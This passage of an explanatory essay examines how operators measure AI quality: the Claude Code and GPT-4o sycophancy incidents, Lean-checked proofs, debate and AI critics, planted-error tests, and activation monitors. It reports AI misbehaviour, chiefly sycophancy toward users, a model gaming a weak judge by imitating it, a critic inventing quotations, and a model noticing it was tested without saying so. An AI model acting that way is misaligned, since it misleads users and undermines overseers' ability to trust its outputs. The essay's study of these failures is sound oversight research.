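A test of model identity would have passed throughout, because neither the model nor the API had changed. The outputs had full integrity for an operator that had specified only the model, but for one that had also specified the effort setting, the system prompt and the handling of earlier reasoning, integrity failed on March 4 and again with each later change. Running the same tasks through the operator's own simple harness would have helped locate the fault, because only the results from Claude Code would have gotten worse.

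The best-known evidence from users was an audit by Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chip maker AMD. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, it covered 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had moved from reading files before changing them to editing straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on Hacker News as bcherny that Anthropic had begun to hide the reasoning from users in February. Session files on a user's computer could therefore lack reasoning that had taken place, which weakens the finding about reasoning. The finding about edits stands, because hiding the reasoning would not have changed which tools Claude used.

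InfoQ writes that the symptoms in the audit "align closely" with Anthropic's three causes, but the dates only partly match. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shift Laurenzo described ran from late February into early March, and the first of the three changes came on March 4. Adaptive thinking, which Anthropic introduced in February to let the model decide how much to reason at each turn, may have contributed. After reading five sessions that users had submitted, bcherny wrote that Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, even though the effort setting was high, and suggested switching adaptive thinking off. One user then reported a huge improvement, but another reported similarly poor results. Anthropic's postmortem does not mention adaptive thinking, so either the company found that it wasn't to blame or the list of causes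 is incomplete.

Estimates of the damage vary widely. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, repeats a claim by the head of the security company TrustedSec that its team measured a 47% drop in code quality. That figure combines defects, security problems and unfinished tasks at one company, so it isn't comparable with the 3% drop Anthropic measured on one evaluation of one change. Nolan also cites tests by Veracode in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks and the older Opus 4.1 in 51%. Those results compare two models, so they aren't evidence that Claude Code got worse during March.

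### GPT-4o in April 2025

Larger or better-targeted tests of the same kind could have found most of the faults in the two Claude cases. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update is different because the main tests did not measure the fault, which was sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before the launch. Results on fixed sets of questions were generally good. Results were also good in an A/B test, which compared the ratings, preferences and usage of a small number of users who received the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had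 discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems. OpenAI weighed the good results against the testers' vague objection and decided to launch.

In the same update, OpenAI had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI then used the same kind of rating as evidence in the A/B test. A model that has learned to please raters will do well when raters judge it, so the test was very unlikely to reveal a problem with the training.

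More data would not have helped. If users preferred the new version in 55% of 10,000 comparisons, the standard error would be half a percentage point and the result would be ten standard errors from an even split, but it would still not show whether the model encourages bad decisions. The test was also short. In its first explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

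The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm and began restoring the old version on Monday. OpenAI's account includes no test scores, and the company calls its explanation of the cause an early assessment. The fault in the release decision is clearer, since only the expert testers were asked for a general impression and no other result indicated the problem.

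### How much complaints prove

Users noticed all three problems before the companies explained them. Willison (2026) concluded that the many complaints in the second Claude case were "grounded in real problems". But people also complain when a product has not changed, or has changed only in ways that don't matter to most users.

Complaints about OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, increased around the launch of a new model in September 2025, although OpenAI's staff had not noticed a problem and its main product statistics did not show one. In October, a team spent a week testing hypotheses one by one. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that the team found several small causes rather than one large one. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and a sampling bug made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Users were also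 running more sessions that were so long that Codex had to summarise the conversation and continue from the summary, and accuracy fell with each summary. These users' results did get worse, but this part of the decline did not require any change in the model.

The team also missed a fault that was present throughout its October investigation. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by a user who publishes as johnzfitch, describes this fault in the Codex releases from October 1, 2025. Codex removed settings that tell other software where to find libraries, so on some computers the programs that Codex ran fell back on much slower methods. In the user's test, one calculation took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.24. OpenAI fixed the fault in January 2026, after the user had reported the cause and a way to reproduce it. The fault affected only certain setups and slowed programs down more than it worsened answers.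 Failing to find a large cause is some evidence against one, but it doesn't prove that users imagined the problems.

In May 2026, complaints about GPT-5.5 received a faster but less complete response. Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's status entry, shows that OpenAI began investigating on May 15 and applied a remedy within nine hours. In *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, Editor J quotes OpenAI's head of Codex as saying the team had fixed two issues that "could explain" about 48 hours of worse results. OpenAI didn't publish a description of either issue, so outsiders can't tell what kind of check would have caught them.

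The complaints about Google's Gemini have no confirmed cause. In October 2026, *Wait, is Google Gemini really getting 'dumber'?* (Walker, 2026) called Gemini's performance as a voice assistant "horrendous" and polled Android Authority readers. The poll drew more than 1,200 votes, and just under 65% of the voters who used Gemini said it had got worse in recent months, according to *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore* (Walker, 2026). The result would have been about the same if only 20% of all Gemini users thought so but were seven and a half times as likely to vote as the others. The readers were also judging several things at once, including a voice assistant, a chatbot and its underlying models, soon after Google had tightened the limits on its cheaper plans.

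On October 1, Google defended the performance of its new Gemini 4, according to Schoon's *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (2026). This defense came a month before the poll result and concerned the launch of one model, so it doesn't address the claim of a decline over several months. Walker's article on the poll contains no reply from Google.

How much a complaint should change an operator's mind depends on how often the same complaint would appear without a fault. As a made-up example, suppose one update in five makes a product worse. If a wave of general complaints follows 90% of the bad updates and 40% of the others, a wave raises the probability of a real decline from 20% to

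0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 36%.

Now suppose that several users report the same specific symptom with examples, and that this happens after 30% of bad updates but only 1% of the others. The probability that the update is bad is then 0.06/(0.06 + 0.008), or 88%. A Thai word in an English answer is such a symptom. So are the deleted files in the reports that Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI as investigating in July 2026. A handful of those reports was enough to establish that, usually, users had given GPT-5.6 full access to their computers without protective restrictions, and the model had confused a temporary folder with the user's home folder.

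Companies can learn more from vague complaints by linking them to data users don't see. After the October investigation began, OpenAI connected each feedback report to the hardware that had handled the conversation. Users don't know which servers they are using, so publicity and low expectations should affect complaints about all groups of servers about equally. If one group draws 20 complaints per 10,000 sessions and another draws 4, bad publicity is unlikely to be the reason for the difference. The comparison fails if the groups handle different work, since servers used for very long conversations, for example, would draw more complaints even if they worked perfectly.

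### Privacy limits on finding the cause

To trace a complaint, a company usually needs to see the conversation. Anthropic says that its privacy controls restrict when engineers may read users' exchanges with Claude, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. In 2025 this kept engineers from seeing the conversations they needed to reproduce the faults. Cherny could diagnose the five Claude Code sessions only because users had posted their feedback IDs.

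The restriction protects people who have told a chatbot about their health or their employer's secrets, and relaxing it for every suspected bug would do more harm than good. But it means engineers mostly see failures that users noticed and chose to report. InfoQ quotes a user who says that in automated work, a drop in quality can go unnoticed until several tasks later.

Some checks need no human reader. A program can count unexpected characters, invalid formats or failed tool calls in live traffic and store only the totals for each group of servers. Engineers can also send their own test requests through the production system, which involves no customer data. In its Codex investigation, OpenAI's team trained models to predict whether users kept using the product from facts such as the hardware, the program version and the time of day. The results gave some support to the team's suspicion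 about the older hardware. None of these methods would catch a fluent wrong answer to an unusual question.

Operators are often better placed than the provider to review users' conversations. The online shop holds its own customers' conversations and can let staff review a random sample, within the privacy terms it has given customers. It can also attach examples to a complaint after removing personal details. But it lacks the provider's information about servers and hidden reasoning, which also limited Laurenzo's audit. Anthropic's engineers had that information but limited access to users' conversations.

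### Which remedies fit which failures

Both companies announced changes to their procedures.

| Failure | Main remedy announced | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | Continuous quality tests on production systems | An average over all servers would still hide a small group |
| Corrupted tokens | Tests for unexpected characters before deployment | A wrong word in the right alphabet would pass |
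| Dropped token | Exact selection of the likeliest tokens, with more steps in FP32 | Other parts of the serving software may contain similar faults |
| Lower default effort | Longer trials and gradual rollouts | Someone still has to decide how much quality to give up for speed |
| Deleted reasoning | More staff on the public version, better automatic code review | Rare conditions may not arise unless tests create them |
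| Length instruction | A broad set of evaluations for every change to the system prompt | Small test sets would miss small drops |
| Sycophancy | Tests for sycophancy, and power to block a launch on expert judgement | Testers may overlook the next unmeasured fault |

Anthropic announced the first three remedies before the Claude Code problems began, but the remedies did not prevent those problems. They concern the servers and the calculation of tokens, whereas the later faults arose in the harness. Continuous tests of the API would have passed in March 2026 because the API was working correctly.

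The evidence for better code review is thin so far. Opus 4.7 found the bug that deleted reasoning when Anthropic gave it the faulty changes and the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 did not. The test covered only one known bug, and the postmortem gives no false alarm rate for harmless changes.

Gradual rollouts address dilution. If 5% of users receive a change, the company can compare them with the other 95% during the same days, and a decline among the 5% appears at its full size. This helps only if the company measures the right thing, as OpenAI's A/B test showed. Letting expert judgement block a launch, as OpenAI decided to do, works better for faults that nobody has thought to measure. It will also delay some good updates, since an update that feels slightly off to a tester is often harmless.

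For operators, the most useful promise is notice of changes. OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it has since promised to announce even subtle changes to the models in ChatGPT. Anthropic has opened a channel to explain its product decisions and made it easier for its staff to audit changes to the system prompt, but it does not promise in its postmortem to tell users about each change. An operator that knows the date of a change can run its regression suite that day. Without notice, it must first detect the decline in its own data, and it may never detect a fault that affects 0.8% of requests.

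## Outputs that reviewers cannot readily check

The quality checks described so far depend on someone who can tell a good output from a bad one. Any careful employee can judge a reply about a shop's returns policy, but few people can judge a treatment plan for a rare disease, a long legal analysis or a new mathematical proof, and those who can may need weeks.

### How a high score can mislead

The argument that measured quality becomes unreliable for such outputs has three premises:

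1. Measured quality is agreement with some evaluator, such as a person, a model judge or a set of tests.
2. On tasks beyond the evaluator's ability, its errors are systematic, so it keeps accepting the same kinds of bad output.
3. Collecting more verdicts of the same kind doesn't reveal these errors.

When reviewers cannot readily check outputs, measured quality can be high while true quality is low. Suppose 60% of a firm's legal analyses are sound, and its reviewers accept 95% of the sound ones and 80% of the unsound ones. The measured quality is then 0.57 + 0.32, or 89%. The margin of error falls from about 6 points after 100 verdicts to below 0.1 after a million, but the estimate is still 29 points too high. The Rogan–Gladen formula could correct it if the firm knew how often its reviewers accept unsound analyses, but to measure that, someone has to know which analyses are unsound.

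More verdicts help when reviewers make independent mistakes. If each of 101 reviewers has a 60% chance of being right about an output, the majority is right 98% of the time. But if a plausible fallacy lowers each reviewer's chance to 40%, the majority is right only 2% of the time.

Experiments on whether voting improves evaluators' judgments have had mixed results. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people recruited online judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. Individual raters agreed with the reference labels 75.1% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority of five or six raters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found no significant gain from panels of three to seven AI judges. In panels of similar judges, a correct minority gave up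 its answer more often than an incorrect minority adopted the correct one. In mixed panels, the reverse was true. An operator therefore learns more by adding a different kind of evaluator than by adding more copies of the same one.

### Proofs that a program can check

Some outputs are much easier to check than to produce. Anyone can confirm that a timetable has no clashes, however long it took to make. Mathematical proofs are a strong example because a program can check them. In the programming language Lean, an author writes definitions, a theorem and its proof as code. A small core program, the kernel, checks that every step follows by fixed rules from the definitions, the axioms and earlier theorems, and rejects any invalid step, however persuasive.

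In November 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture with a proof that passed Lean's checks. The conjecture concerns shapes with n flat sides in d dimensions, as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. The diameter of such a shape is the most edges needed to get from one corner to another. A cube has six sides in three dimensions and a diameter of 3. The conjecture held that a single polynomial in n and d limits the diameter of every such shape. The disproof is 57 pages long (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*). A mathematician who only wants to know whether the conjecture is false can skip most of those pages and check that the Lean code states the theorem and definitions correctly.

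People still have to check whether a formal statement says what its author meant, because Lean checks only the statement's proof. For example, Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers, so a formula with a subtraction may not mean what it means in a textbook. A statement can also be empty. "Every customer who is both under 18 and over 65 gets a discount" is true of any shop, including one that gives no discounts. *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！*, by the Chinese technology writer 梦晨 (2026), describes an audit of five widely used Lean benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, including false statements, empty theorems and unreliable axioms, although all of this material had passed the machine check.

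The checked theorem may also cover only part of a result. In December 2026, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the sphere's smooth structure. Lean accepted the central theorem, which provides one counterexample. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the six accompanying papers also state that there are infinitely many.

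A dispute over another result, from the summer of 2026, shows how hard it can be to confirm a formal statement. Connes's rigidity conjecture says that if two groups (a type of algebraic structure) satisfy certain conditions and generate the same algebra, they must be the same group. OpenAI's model constructed two different groups as a counterexample, in 37,000 lines of Lean code. A day later, J. L. Nielsen argued that one of the groups fails the conditions, and Lean also accepted formal versions of Nielsen's objections. Both sets of proofs can be valid if they are about different objects. 梦晨 lists three possible explanations: the code defines one of the conditions differently from the original, the proof covers only part of the group, or the group in the code isn't the one in OpenAI's written description. In the last case, the code could still disprove the conjecture, and only the description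 would be wrong. Nielsen writes in the abstract, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), that the conjecture "remains open", but that doesn't follow unless Nielsen rules out the last explanation.

Formal proof greatly reduces what people have to check, but it requires an exact statement of what a good output is. People can write such a statement for a program that calculates refunds, but not for a treatment plan or a market forecast.

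### Splitting the work into parts

Reviewers who can't judge a whole report may be able to judge each claim in it. But if each of 50 claims has an independent 1% chance of containing an error that reviewers miss, the chance that the report is free of errors is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Checking claims one by one can also miss faults that don't lie in any single claim. For example, a legal analysis can describe 40 cases correctly but omit the one that overrules them.

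Finding a fault in one part of an output doesn't show that its conclusion is wrong. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) note in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that a solution to a mathematical problem can reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. A judge that finds the flaw may still have to solve the problem itself to check the answer.

Reviewers also have to know which parts matter. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The freelancers saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knew it was right "most of the time", and could spend about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of more specific questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to test its answer. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts considered at least one of the listed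 questions useful, but often fewer than half.

The lists didn't help. Freelancers with a list were right 73% of the time and those without one 74%. GPT-4 itself was right on 75% of the questions, so someone who accepted every answer would have done about as well. Both groups also became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

### Waiting for the outcome

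A hospital that can't judge an AI's treatment plans can wait to see how the patients do. Recovery doesn't depend on a reviewer's opinion of the plan, which is a good argument against defining quality as agreement with an evaluator. But if outcomes take a year to observe and the provider replaces its model every few months, the hospital will be evaluating a model it no longer uses.

Outcomes also have other causes, which can make a useless plan look good. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, half are frail, and 20% of the frail patients and 5% of the others return to hospital within a month, whatever the plan. Doctors follow the AI's plan for 100 frail patients and 400 others. Of these 500, 20 frail patients and 20 others return, or 8%. Of the 500 whose doctors reject the plan, 80 frail patients and 5 others return, or 17%. The plan seems to halve the rate although it has no effect.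 The hospital can remove this distortion by comparing frail patients only with other frail patients, but it can't do this for differences it hasn't recorded.

Random assignment deals with unrecorded differences too. The hospital lets chance decide which patients get the AI's plan and compares the two groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the return rate from 10% to 8%, it needs

7.84 × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 0.02² ≈ 3,200

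patients in each group. Few operators can repeat such a trial for every update.

Some outcomes never become visible. A lender that follows an AI's advice learns whether the applicants it accepted repay their loans, but not whether those it rejected would have.

### AI help for reviewers

An AI critic can look for evidence or argue against an answer, which might let people review work they couldn't judge alone. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind report the most favourable results, using an AI checker that researches each sentence on the web. They ran it 50 times per sentence, took the majority verdict, and measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed. It matched the reference labels on 87.7% of the sentences, more than the human majority did. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human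 majority. Giving those sentences to people produced about 30 more correct verdicts and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

They then tested nine kinds of AI help on sentences for which the checker's confidence was low. Search results with selected quotations worked best. When the checker's verdict was right, raters with this help were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% without help. When the verdict was wrong, the help did not measurably reduce their accuracy. Raters who also saw the checker's reasoning and verdicts were right 86% of the time when the checker was right, but were significantly less accurate than unassisted raters when it was wrong.

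With quotations, the human majority got 84.5% of the 280 sentences right, and the combined system reached 91.3%. Practice may explain part of this gain, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, experienced raters scored 82.7% on the full set without help. Quotations no longer made a significant difference, and raters were less accurate when shown the full output with verdicts and confidence.

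The reference labels in this study came from more careful human raters, so the task was difficult for the participants but possible for other people. The study can't show whether the same help works on outputs that no available expert can judge.

Other experiments have been less encouraging. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people answered difficult questions before and after a conversation with an older OpenAI model that was right 75% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. Some participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They did better than the others on questions the model got wrong, but not significantly better overall.

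Carro and colleagues tested debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, taking three turns each. The human judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading the debate and 57.6% afterwards. A single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time, made no significant difference. These percentages match 38 and 53 correct answers from 92 judges. If that was the sample, the 95% interval for the final accuracy is about 47% to 68%, so although debate corrected some false beliefs, the judges may still have been no more accurate than chance.

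When AI models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Stronger systems may also be harder to oversee. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments with four oversight games, in which debate worked best but every method succeeded less often as the system under review grew stronger.

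AI help can also make reviewers agree without making them more accurate. In a pilot described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI-written critique of a research paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original conference reviewers, who had written their own critiques, gave it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Ratings of a single paper are weak evidence, but we would expect a narrower spread if the shared critique anchored the ratings. An operator that treated agreement between reviewers as a sign of reliability would count the narrower spread as an improvement.

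### Planting errors to test reviewers

An operator can measure how much its reviewers miss by inserting known errors into outputs before the review. The reviewers don't know which errors are planted, and the operator removes them all afterwards. If reviewers catch C of P planted errors and also find R real ones, the estimated number of real errors is

N = R·P/C.

Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, or 60%, and find 12 real ones. If they also catch 60% of real errors, there are about 20 real errors (12/0.6), and they missed about eight. With such small counts, the true number could plausibly be from 12 to about 28.

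The estimate holds only if real and planted errors are equally hard to spot. If reviewers catch only 20% of real errors, the 12 they found imply 60. Planting errors of varying difficulty helps. Suppose the 50 consisted of 25 easy errors, of which reviewers caught 23, and 25 hard ones, of which they caught 7. If six of the 12 real errors were easy and six were hard, the estimate becomes

6 × 25/23 + 6 × 25/7 ≈ 28,

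instead of 20.

Planted errors are limited as a test of how well reviewers check outputs beyond their ability. Someone has to think of each error, so the planted set will lack those that nobody at the company would recognise. Errors that came to light later, through complaints or outcomes, are a useful addition, and the operator can plant them in similar outputs to see whether reviewers catch them.

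Planted errors are also a good way to test an AI critic. The operator has two groups of reviewers check the same outputs, one with the critic and one without it, then compares their results separately for errors that the critic noticed and errors that it missed. Jain and colleagues found the harm from AI verdicts only because they separated their results in this way.

### Optimising against the score

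An evaluator's errors become more damaging when someone uses its scores to improve the system. Training or selection then favours outputs that the evaluator scores highly, including bad ones that it wrongly accepts. User ratings had this effect in the sycophancy case at OpenAI.

To measure the effect, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge read each solution and marked the final answer right or wrong. The model's reward was the share of favourable verdicts in eight attempts. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

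The reward rose throughout training, but accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The model learned to use authoritative language, declare problems flawed and insert comments that imitated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained such imitation. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Averaging eight verdicts didn't prevent any of this, which supports the premise that more verdicts of the same kind don't reveal systematic errors.

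To track how well the judge could still tell right from wrong, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient,

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. TP and FP are the right and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and FN and TN are the right and wrong ones that it rejects. In this made-up example with 100 solutions, a dashboard that showed only the acceptance rate would report a great improvement:

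| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted | 63 of 70 | 64 of 65 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 9 of 30 | 31 of 35 |
| Acceptance rate | 72% | 95% |
| True accuracy | 70% | 65% |
| MCC | 0.61 | 0.22 |

In the experiment, adding a critic reduced the problem. The same model learned to argue against its own solutions, and the judge read both sides. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, and the judge's MCC remained stable for much longer. A model rewarded directly for correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. But critics can exploit a judge too. Without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing very long arguments, and with a weaker judge it invented quotations.

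An operator that never trains a model can cause a milder form of this problem by choosing among prompts. Suppose it tries 50 prompts, and both their true quality and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 2 points. The top-scoring prompt will on average score about 6.4 points above the mean, but only half of that lead reflects better quality. The operator should have people, or a judge not used in the selection, rescore the winning prompt on new requests.

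Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, so it helps to measure quality on a random sample of real requests, which don't look like tests.

### Monitors that read internal activity

If neither people nor other models can judge an output from its text, the activations of the model that wrote it (the numbers it computes internally) may contain further evidence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to turn activations into readable text. One copy of the model converts a list of activations into a description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for a close reconstruction, so the description has to preserve information about the activations. This doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so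 the researchers confirmed their findings with other methods. In checks before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model had registered that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, now gives priority to research that can help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One of the main reasons given in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) is a concern that people will catch fewer problems by reading outputs and written reasoning, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic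 already runs monitors that build on translations of models' internal activity, but its team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The UK's AI Security Institute is similarly cautious about monitoring in general, and its *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many techniques are new and that their limits are "poorly understood".

These monitors have a narrower use in measuring quality than in detecting concealment. If an assistant's activations indicate a 14-day limit but the limit in its reply is 30 days, a monitor might catch the mismatch. But if the assistant has misread the policy, its activations and its reply may both indicate 30 days, leaving no mismatch to catch. Operators also need access to the activations, which providers of closed models don't normally give them.

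Someone also has to measure how often a monitor is right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a model that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave. Agents with access to the descriptions did better than those without. The trained misbehavior is a planted error on a larger scale, so the result carries over to real faults only if they are about as easy to find as the planted one.
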